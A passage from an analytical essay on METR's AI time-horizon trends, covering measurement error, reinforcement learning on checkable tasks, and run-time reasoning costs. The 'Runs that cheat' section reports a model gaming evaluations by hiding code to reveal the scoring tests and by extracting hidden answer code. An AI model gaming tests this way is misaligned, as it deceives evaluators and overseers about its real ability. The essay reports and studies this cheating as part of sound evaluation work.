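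Analysts also disagree about how long the time horizons are. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If a few tasks are unusually hard, an agent needs some margin on the others to reach 80%. METR's March note suggests instead that the horizons are too short. Moss thinks the error would change every model's horizon by a similar factor, leaving the doubling time unchanged, and estimates that it changes forecasts by at most about a year.

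### Runs that cheat

Agents sometimes pass a task by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR searches the records of each run by hand, by keyword and with language models. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to rescore them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) reports that METR normally scores a cheating run as a failure.

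That rule made little difference while cheating was rare, but it became decisive in June 2026. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that month, before its release, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests later used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

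GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours with those runs scored as failures and about 270 hours with them scored as successes, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* (2026). The gap is 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The scoring also determines whether the model counts towards the trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol set no record at 11.3 hours but would have been far above every earlier model at 270 hours.

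Neither figure is a fair estimate of what the model can do. Scoring a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly, while scoring the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The gap between the figures is so wide partly because TH1.1 has only five tasks of 16 hours or longer, so a few extra successes can shift the fitted curve greatly beyond that point.

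Cheating could bias the doubling time in either direction. If newer models cheat more and METR catches them, their measured horizons are too short and the trend looks too slow, whereas undetected cheating makes the trend look too fast. METR's revision of its tasks provides a rough test for the models of 2024 and 2025. When METR created TH1.1, it removed or repaired tasks with loopholes. If undetected cheating had inflated the best models' horizons, they should have fallen, but the horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose. METR changed many other things at the same time, so the test is weak, but it doesn't support the idea that cheating produced the speedup.

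### Uncertainty in the human times

METR uses the same human times for all the models, and these times are the part of the measurement it is least sure about. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis accounted for the small number of attempts behind each average, the rougher estimates for tasks where nobody had succeeded, and the failed attempts that METR leaves out. These adjustments changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

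Counting people's failed attempts made the largest difference of these. If two people finish a task in an hour and two others give up, METR records one hour, although the typical person would need longer. Including the failures increased the estimated task lengths, which raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. It also added uncertainty, which widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%.

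None of this changes the doubling time much. Even if Claude Opus 4.5 got the whole 47% increase and the first GPT-4 got only 28%, the doubling time between them would shorten by four days, from 151 to 147. Korenblit found something similar with a separate model of errors in the human times. The results barely changed when Korenblit increased the assumed error by more than half, after a comment from METR's side suggested that the researchers' estimates were less accurate than the model assumed.

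Both analyses deal with errors that affect short and long tasks alike. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's better contractors took on the harder tasks. If they did, the recent models' measured horizons would be too short, and progress would have been faster than it looked. If the true times for tasks of several hours were twice the measured times, and the measured times for tasks of a few minutes were correct, the doubling time from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 would be 131 days instead of 151.

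METR's March note suggests the opposite error, because the longest recorded times are probably too long. If tasks of several hours took half as long as recorded, the same doubling time would be 179 days. ErnestScribbler has asked METR which contractors attempted which tasks. Those data could settle the question about the contractors, but they would not resolve the uncertainty about the 26 long tasks in TH1.1 whose lengths METR has only estimated.

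## Whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks caused the speedup

None of METR's corrections brings the doubling time for recent models back to seven months, so something probably changed in 2024 or 2025. The usual explanation is that AI companies began training models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This is plausible because METR's tasks are problems of that kind, but it is hard to prove because companies publish little about how they train, and because progress seems to have sped up some months before the first reasoning model came out.

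### How the training works

Take a small coding task. A function crashes when it reads 29 February from a file of dates, and the model has to repair it. The project comes with unit tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the right results. One round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then has four steps:

1. The model writes several complete attempts at the repair. They differ because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random.
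2. A program runs the unit tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
4. It adjusts the model slightly, so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the group's average and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to that attempt, the adjustment pushes up the sum

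Σ (rᵢ − r̄) log pᵢ

If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Nobody has to show the model a good solution. If attempts where the model starts by writing out the leap-year rule pass more often, it will learn to write out such rules more often.

The model learns nothing from a round in which every attempt gets the same reward. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of eight-attempt rounds include a success. At a 50% success rate, more than 99% of rounds include both successes and failures. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and each improvement lets the model learn from harder problems.

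Agentic training applies the same idea to long runs. The model gets a whole project instead of one function. It searches the files, runs the program, reads the error message, edits the code and runs the tests again, perhaps dozens of times. The whole run counts as one attempt, usually with a reward only at the end. This makes training expensive, since an hour of work may yield a single pass or fail, but a pass rewards the model for everything that led to a working repair, including undoing a bad edit. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes both models as using tools while reasoning, after large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, from the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, credits reinforcement learning with keeping models coherent for longer, which lets them plan and use tools.

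### Why error recovery matters more on long tasks

A model that learns to repair its own mistakes gains little on short questions, where it makes few mistakes, but more on long tasks, where mistakes add up. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of its steps, and any mistake it doesn't repair makes the whole task fail. If it repairs none, its chance of completing a task of n steps is 0.98ⁿ, which falls to one half at 34 steps. If training then teaches it to repair three out of four mistakes, only 0.5% of steps leave an unrepaired mistake. Its score on one-step questions rises from 98% to 99.5%, which hardly shows on a benchmark, while its 50% horizon rises from 34 steps to 138.

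Real tasks are less uniform than this, and measured success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer. But the failures that Kwa and colleagues categorized fit the idea, since o1 got stuck repeating a failed action much less often than GPT-4 did.

By the same arithmetic, repairing more mistakes could produce either a one-off jump in the horizon or a faster trend. If an agent learns to repair three-quarters of its mistakes and then gets no better at it, its horizon quadruples once. For the horizon to keep doubling every four months, the share of steps that leave an unrepaired mistake has to keep halving every four months. Reinforcement learning can therefore explain a faster trend only if the training kept improving quickly, and the obvious way to improve it was to do more of it.

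### How much reinforcement learning companies did

OpenAI gave the clearest sign that reinforcement learning compute was growing. Its *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* says the company increased both training compute and reasoning at run time by another order of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that the tenfold increase in training compute from o1 to o3 almost certainly refers to the reinforcement learning stage alone. OpenAI's chart plots scores on the AIME maths competition against training compute, and an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute already scores about 25%. If the chart counted all training compute, that version could hardly have solved any of the problems. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1.

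The absolute amounts are less certain. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of reinforcement learning compute, both in floating-point operations (FLOP) and relative to pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Model | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | about 4 × 10¹⁹ | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ | under 1% |
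| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| o3 | – | about 10% |
| Grok 4 | – | between 10% and 100% |

If o3 used 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and o1 started from a similar base model, o1's share was about 1%. The top of the range for Grok 4 comes from a slide xAI showed at the model's launch in July 2025. On these figures, reinforcement learning compute may have grown from about 1% of pre-training compute to a comparable amount in seven months, though the estimates for o3 and Grok 4 are partly guesses.

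The two smallest entries show why compute is an imperfect measure of this training. Llama-Nemotron scores about as well as o1 on benchmarks, but Nvidia first trained it on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft likewise first trained its model on text from o3-mini. A company can get much of the benefit of another company's reinforcement learning by training on the output of that company's model, which takes a small fraction of the compute.

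Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working to increase it to hundreds of millions and then billions. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* reports that Ege Erdil, who had estimated the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $1 million, expected AI progress to accelerate in 2025 partly for this reason. His prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation offered afterwards because he made it before most of the year's models came out.

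*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) later reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations in total to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's central estimate for Grok 4 is five times that threshold. Anthropic therefore kept advancing, at least with most of its models, without the enormous training runs that Amodei seemed to promise in his essay.

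### Why growth from a small base has to slow

The argument for a temporary burst depends on how soon reinforcement learning stops being a small share of training compute. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows 1,000-fold in a year, whereas total training compute grows about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, reinforcement learning's share rises 250-fold a year. It would catch up with the total after ten months if it started at 1%, and after 15 months if it started at 0.1%. From then on it could grow only about fourfold a year, unless companies cut back on pre-training. If the share was 1% for o1 in December 2024, the fast phase would have ended around October 2025.

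How much this would slow the growth of time horizons depends on how strongly they respond to reinforcement learning. From o1 to o3, ten times as much reinforcement learning came with a horizon 2.3 times as long (39 to 91 minutes). If the extra training caused the whole increase, and each further tenfold increase in training has the same effect, tenfold growth every four months would lengthen horizons about 13-fold a year, slightly faster than METR's trend since 2024. Fourfold growth a year would lengthen them only 1.7-fold, slower than even the old trend. These estimates rest on a single pair of models, and o3 also reasoned for longer at run time, so the effect of training alone is probably smaller. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that the large scale-ups had produced no very large jumps, which fits a response of about this size.

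In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, used OpenAI's benchmark charts to reach a more pessimistic estimate. He estimates that a company typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation at run time. A 10,000-fold increase takes 16 months if reinforcement learning grows tenfold every four months, but more than six and a half years if it grows fourfold a year.

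Compute is one constraint. Epoch AI points out that companies may also run short of problems that are hard, varied and checkable, and that the experiments needed to find good ones may cost far more than the final training run. But it also says that better data and algorithms may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models so far, in which case slower growth in compute would matter less.

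A comment on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* goes further and attributes the whole speedup to reinforcement learning catching up with pre-training. The commenter thought the catch-up was almost complete by Grok 4 and would permanently move the old trend forward by less than a year. The horizons of late 2025 don't contradict this, since they were about 2.5 times as long as the seven-month trend predicted, a lead of nine months.

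### The same base model with and without the training

The best evidence that reinforcement learning mattered comes from models that share a base, or nearly do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. The two had roughly the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but their capability scores on the ECI were 127 and 149. At the pace before 2024, that 22-point gain would have taken more than two and a half years, but OpenAI achieved it in 11 months. As Kaplan explains, pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a model can improve greatly in that stage without any change in its loss.

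*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one break to the losses of 13 OpenAI base models, which OpenAI published in November 2026. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then about seven times as fast. So the big change in OpenAI's pre-training came nearly two years too late to explain a speedup in 2024. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years before that.

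OpenAI's time horizons followed a very different path over the same period. They rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o in 14 months, then to 137 minutes for GPT-5 in the next 15 months. A fit with only one break could miss a smaller change in 2024, and OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. Even so, it would take a strange coincidence for pre-training to be the main cause of the speedup.

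It is less clear how much the extra training adds to a horizon. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* names GPT-4o as the likely predecessor of o1 and says that o1's gains did not come from a large increase in training compute. o1's horizon was 4.3 times as long as GPT-4o's. The gain was much smaller for DeepSeek, whose R1 had a horizon of 27 minutes, 1.5 times the 18 minutes of its base model, DeepSeek-V3. METR's intervals for these two overlap widely, at 9 to 34 minutes for DeepSeek-V3 and 13 to 51 for R1. DeepSeek may also have trained R1 mainly on self-contained problems, which would help less with long runs that use tools.

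Either factor could have caused a one-off jump. The step from o1 to o3 is better evidence for a steeper slope, because OpenAI scaled up an existing training stage for o3, but it is only one step.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, credits pre-training with most AI progress in general. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the other methods as mostly ways of using what a model has learned by predicting text. This is compatible with the evidence above. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the base model sometimes produces, so the same training might have done little for a 2021 model. But steady improvement in base models does not by itself explain why the time horizons of OpenAI's models began growing faster when they did.

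### The problem of timing

If reasoning models caused the speedup, it should not have started before they were released. Epoch AI's best estimate for the date of the break in the ECI is April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, fits a broken line to METR's horizons and finds that the faster trend begins in February or March 2024 and that several models without reasoning training lie on it.

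Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the hardest case to explain. METR originally estimated the June 2024 version's horizon at 19 minutes, twice GPT-4o's. The October version reached 30 minutes, ahead of o1-preview's 22. Neither version of Sonnet was a reasoning model. More training compute can't explain the gain either. Epoch AI estimates that the June version took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for the first GPT-4, but the June version's horizon was three and a half times as long as GPT-4's.

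One reply is that the date of the break is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ECI break runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, though even that ends 24 days before o1-preview. The LessWrong author refitted the line many times, leaving out a fifth of the models each time, and half of the resulting dates fell between late February and early May 2024. METR's list has no frontier model between November 2023 and May 2024, so those dates mostly fall in a gap where the data provide little evidence of when the break came. Epoch AI's own fit to METR's horizons put the break in October.

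Epoch AI's fit also required the two segments to meet at the break, so it could not include a jump. Its later comparison found both a jump of nearly five points in September 2024 and a rise from 6 to 14 points a year. The steeper of those lines, extended backwards, meets the shallower one about seven and a half months earlier, around the start of February. A fit that doesn't allow jumps will therefore tend to put the break too early, between February and September, and April is in that range. Resampling the models would not reveal this error, because every resample is fitted the same way. This makes the April date much weaker evidence, but it doesn't affect the evidence from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

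The usual reply for that model is that Anthropic was already using reinforcement learning on code, without training the model to write long chains of reasoning. A commenter on the LessWrong post recalled that people suspected this at the time because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so much better at software engineering than at other things. The suspicion is reasonable, and if Amodei is right about huge gains from $1 million, even a small amount of such training would have been worthwhile. But it is a guess about an undisclosed method, and other guesses fit as well. Commenters also suggested that the training data was cleaner and included a larger share of software engineering.

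The reply also limits what Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and other models can show. If models without the reasoning label were already trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the two lines don't separate models with that training from models without it, and Epoch AI's warning that several changes arrived together applies fully.

A November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, splits the ECI frontier by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that each company sped up when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If the cause were industry-wide, such as better chips, the two speedups should have come closer together.

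The pattern is suggestive, but Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before its break, so reinforcement learning explains the break only if Anthropic scaled up that training late. The rival explanation is that coding agents had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic's time horizons, as measured by METR, doubled about every four months from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, a period in which the company's ECI scores show no speedup. METR's record includes no earlier Anthropic models, so it is unclear whether the horizons had been growing more slowly before.

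### Whether compute growth sped up instead

A rival account makes computing power the driver and treats training methods as something that computing power buys. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a formula in which the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

Y = F(AC)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute E:

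dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ) E^λ

Here λ sets how much experiments help, and a positive φ means that improvements get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, A^(−φ)E^λ. That rate can stay constant only if A^φ grows as fast as E^λ, so algorithms settle into growing λ/φ times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of the total, then

growth of Y = γ (1 + λ/φ) × growth of total compute

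where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ is constant, because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of horizons. With OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

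On this account, going from seven-month to four-month doublings requires compute to grow 1.75 times as fast on a log scale. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to start growing about 11-fold a year, and there is no sign that it did. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's total research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and their estimates follow a nearly straight line on a log scale up to 2025. They had to make some guesses about chips and prices to convert dollars to operations, so they could have missed a modest change, but a change from fourfold to 11-fold a year would be hard to miss for long.

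Compute estimates for final training runs support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used about three times as much compute as that of the first GPT-4, released 29 months earlier, while the time horizon grew 26-fold. Grok 4 used roughly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and had a shorter horizon.

However, the paper cannot settle whether there was a speedup, because it assumes steady horizon growth through 2025. Its experimental support comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share a training recipe. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon within families, though horizons levelled off somewhat among the largest models. None of the models in either family is a reasoning model, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, so the test provides little evidence about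 how horizons respond to reinforcement learning.

The two accounts can also be combined. Reasoning training could be one unusually large improvement in A, in which case horizons would jump and then grow in proportion to compute again, at the old rate. Sustained faster growth would require algorithms to keep improving faster than before. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms contribute 3.5-fold gains a year. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, four-month doublings would require those gains to rise to about 25-fold a year. Ho and colleagues put algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, with estimates from different model families running from no gain to 50-fold. These measurements are too uncertain to confirm or rule out such a change. Kaplan, who works at Anthropic, thinks algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which favours a cause in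 training methods over one in raw compute but doesn't single out reinforcement learning.

### What a controlled test would need

A proper test would train several copies of one base model. One copy would get only ordinary instruction training, another would add reinforcement learning on short checkable problems, and a third would add agentic training with tools. A fourth would use the same extra compute for more pre-training, to show whether the method matters or only the amount of compute. All would attempt the same tasks with the same agent software and the same limit on run-time compute, since models trained with reinforcement learning also tend to reason for longer. Some of the tasks should look nothing like the training problems. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, and Epoch AI suggests this is because companies had not trained for its restrictive setup, although it has only about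 a year of earlier data there.

That would measure the effect on the level of the horizon. Testing the effect on the slope would require training models with several amounts of reinforcement learning, each perhaps ten times the last, to see whether every increase multiplies the horizon by a similar factor. The experimenter would also have to repeat the comparison on base models from, say, 2023 and 2025. If the older base model gained just as much, the introduction of the training would be enough to explain when the speedup began. If it gained little, the speedup also required better base models.

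Outsiders can't afford to run this experiment on frontier models, but the companies may already have most of what it requires. OpenAI's chart of AIME scores shows versions of o1 and o3 across four orders of magnitude of training compute. If OpenAI kept those versions, METR could run its tasks on them and plot time horizon against the amount of reinforcement learning, with the base model held nearly fixed.

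## How much longer reasoning at run time contributes

The training described above improves each step of a model's work and also teaches the model to take many more steps before it answers. A company pays for better steps once, during training, but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. If longer reasoning produced most of the speedup, the speedup could end when running the models becomes too expensive.

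### Two effects of the same training

As a simplification, suppose a model's time horizon is

h = q × x^s

where x is the run-time compute it spends on a task, q is the quality of its work at a given level of spending, and s is how strongly the horizon responds to spending. For people s is about 1, because a task twice as long takes twice as many paid hours. Agents may start near 1, but their curves flatten until extra compute gains almost nothing.

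Suppose q alone would have kept horizons doubling every seven months. Growth in x would then have to add 1.3 doublings a year to bring the doubling time down to four months. The table shows how fast compute per task would have to grow, and how the agent's cost per hour of human work would change if the price of compute stayed the same.

| Response to spending (s) | Compute per task after a year | Cost per hour of human work after a year |
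|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | 0.3 times |
| 1/3 | 14 times | 1.8 times |
| 1/10 | about 7,400 times | about 930 times |

Longer reasoning can therefore raise horizons quickly while models still write little and s is high. A company can introduce it in a single release, since a model that writes 30 times as much doesn't need a training run 30 times as large. But once the curve flattens, each further doubling of the horizon costs far more than the last, and eventually hiring a person is cheaper.

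### Ord's argument

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the effects of training and longer reasoning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores. He assumed that its base was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. The reasoning model's benchmark scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes. Ord extended that line back to the older model's token count to estimate what the reasoning model would score with equally short answers. He credited any gain over the older model's score at that length to training, and the rest to longer reasoning.

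| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to suggest that better training and longer reasoning contributed equally to the improvement. They compared the older model with the new one with its reasoning switched off. But the new model still wrote about twice as much as the older one, so some of the improvement that seemed to come from better training came from longer answers.

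Ord's percentages depend on whether he counts the effect of training or of longer reasoning first. The older model might have gained almost nothing from 30 times as many tokens, because it had not learned to use them. Counting the extra tokens first would then credit nearly the whole gain to training. Ord accepts that training makes long reasoning useful, so his percentages are best read as showing how much of the gain users have to keep paying for. They also come from one pair of models answering exam questions, so they are weak evidence of how the gain would split for agents working on METR's tasks.

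Ord is most concerned about cost. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he points out that the extra training for the first reasoning models was cheap, but that getting their best results could make each use 30 times as expensive. Later generations did improve at the same reasoning length. Ord found that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on two benchmarks. This is a gain in q, though he thinks it took about ten times as much reinforcement learning.

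In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated the hourly cost of METR's agents from a METR chart that shows how each agent's time horizon grows with spending. He divided the cost of a task at a given horizon by the length of the task. The human engineers on the chart cost about $120 an hour. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest point and $13 where its curve levelled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that unsustainable spending was driving part of METR's trend.

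The cost figures for o3 and GPT-5 are uncertain because METR estimated their prices from the prices of o1, an expensive model. Ord noticed that OpenAI's models looked unusually expensive compared with Anthropic's and xAI's, and warned that the true figures could be several times lower. Without o3 and GPT-5, there is much less evidence that the hourly cost is rising.

### Greenblatt's reply

Spending per task can also rise because the tasks get bigger. Greenblatt (2026) uses "inference scaling" to mean getting better results by spending more at run time. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an article for Redwood Research, he argues that only an increase relative to the cost of a human doing the same task should count.

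Suppose an agent with a 30-minute horizon spends $1 on a task that would cost $60 in human pay, and a later agent with a four-hour horizon spends $8 on a task that would cost $480. Spending per task has risen eightfold, but both agents cost 1.7% of human pay, so spending and horizon could both rise eightfold again without making agents less competitive. If the later agent had spent $80 instead, it would cost 17% of human pay, and another tenfold rise in that share would make it more expensive than the person.

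Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. He expects better models to extend the range over which doubling the spending doubles the horizon, and to be slightly cheaper within that range. But he thinks some advances, such as those behind the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably used much more compute relative to human cost. The article's charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but are not evidence of which kind of progress occurred.

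In METR's published records of agent runs, successful runs on tasks near a model's 50% horizon typically cost about 3% of human pay at listed token prices, and that share shows no upward trend across models. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. These costs are far below Ord's figure because he used spending limits. To reach its full horizon on METR's chart, an agent needs a limit high enough for some successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. Dividing that limit by the horizon therefore overstates the hourly cost, as if a two-hour task needed the budget of a four-hour one.

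The speedup also holds when spending is capped. If a run counts as a success only when it costs less than 1/32 of human pay, horizons since 2024 still double about every three months. Successful runs are probably cheaper than typical ones, and counting failures noticeably raises the costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3. Even so, Greenblatt has the stronger argument about cost. An agent that costs 3% of human pay could become about 33 times as expensive per hour of human work before it cost as much as a person.

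Longer reasoning may still have produced much of the gain while remaining cheap. If so, Ord would be right about the source of the progress but wrong about how soon it must stop. The limit also moves as costs fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts Ord's framing as useful but argues that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that the data on how reinforcement learning scales are limited.

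### What larger token budgets change

METR tries to keep token budgets from affecting its horizons by giving agents enough tokens for their success rate to level off. In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) calls this reporting the score at a "practical plateau" and points out that the method fails if the curve never flattens. Its GPT-5 evaluation may have stopped too early for this reason. Under this method, a newer model can also have a longer horizon partly because it keeps making progress at budgets where an older one had stalled. In a METR chart of horizons against tokens, Ord found that o3 and GPT-5 had longer horizons than o1 overall but did worse at small budgets. Their improvement over o1 therefore depended on letting them generate more tokens.

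*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared generations of models at equal token budgets. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks with the same agent software. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, at least ten times the usual limits, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, mostly because they could solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably, not simply because they needed fewer tokens to reach the old results.

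The two effects are hard to separate even at equal budgets, because models improve partly by getting better at using a large budget. The setup was also generous, since a model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs the software reported whether each was right. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, extra tokens hardly helped any model.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the clearest figures for horizons, though only on narrow cybersecurity tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best 80% horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. A sevenfold gain from 20 times the tokens corresponds to an s of about 0.65. At that rate, compute per task would have to grow about fourfold a year to shorten the doubling time from seven months to four, and the cost per hour of human work would still halve each year. If METR's tasks respond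 in the same way, longer reasoning could therefore account for a speedup of this size without soon reaching a cost limit.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. An evaluator who kept an old budget would have missed part of the growth, and one who raised the budget only for newer models would overstate it.

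AISI also compared the length of 211 METR tasks with the fewest tokens that any of 20 models needed to solve each one. Across these and its own tasks, the tokens required rose with human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1. That supports Greenblatt's view that longer tasks mostly cost more because they involve more work. But AISI's rounded examples, thousands of tokens for a minute of human work and millions for an hour, imply a power of about 1.7, which would mean that longer tasks need many more tokens per hour of human work. The exponent is too uncertain to show whether Greenblatt is right.

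METR has since proposed a measure that includes cost, the "expenditure horizon", which is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. Agents tend to outperform people on small budgets but fall behind as the budget grows. METR (2026) illustrated this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If longer reasoning only helped agents reach the level where their performance plateaus, METR's usual time horizon could grow while the expenditure horizon stayed the same.

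### Models that answer without written reasoning

Another way to estimate the contribution of written reasoning is to test models without it. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff report how 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, did on 43 benchmarks when prompts and restrictions on the output format kept them from writing out a chain of thought (CoT) before answering. The benchmarks cover maths, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related tasks such as hiding messages in text.

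The researchers measured each question's difficulty in two ways. One was the time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks already had human times, the team ran small trials for others, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. The other was the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini used in a successful attempt, out of eight attempts. The team dropped questions that o3-mini never solved. They then fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses.

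| Measure | GPT-5.5's 50% horizon | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 | 167–691 |
| o3-mini reasoning tokens | about 1,500 tokens | 437 | 341–571 |

For comparison, Ward and colleagues give a doubling time of 182 days for METR's agentic tasks, where models can write out their reasoning. The trends with and without written reasoning diverge after GPT-4. The researchers conclude that most capability gains since then have come from written reasoning, and that models have improved much less at solving problems without it.

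Horizons without written reasoning have grown more slowly than METR's, which fits the earlier evidence that better base models did not cause the speedup on their own. Taken at face value, these results imply that written reasoning accounts for about half of the growth since 2019 and more than half since GPT-4.

The exact share is much less certain. The interval for the human-time measure includes 182 days, so that measure alone can't rule out equal growth. The token measure has a narrower interval that excludes 182 days, but it counts o3-mini's tokens instead of human minutes, and the team did not model the uncertainty in those counts. Growth was still slower when the researchers left out any one model, used only questions with measured human times, or looked at each subject separately, with doubling times by subject ranging from 246 to 387 days.

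The two series also use different tasks. A three-minute maths question and a three-hour software project require different skills, and an agent can't do the project without writing code, running it and reading the errors. Some of the gap between the series could therefore come from faster progress at agentic work rather than from written reasoning. Banning reasoning may also put modern models at an unfair disadvantage, since they were trained to rely on it, and this would make the slower trend look slower than it is.

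Even a perfect comparison of this kind would not isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because GPT-4 also wrote out its reasoning on METR's tasks. The gap therefore includes improvements in how well models reason in writing as well as in how much they write. To separate the two, METR would have to run old and new models on its own tasks with the same limits on reasoning tokens.

### METR's note on output tokens

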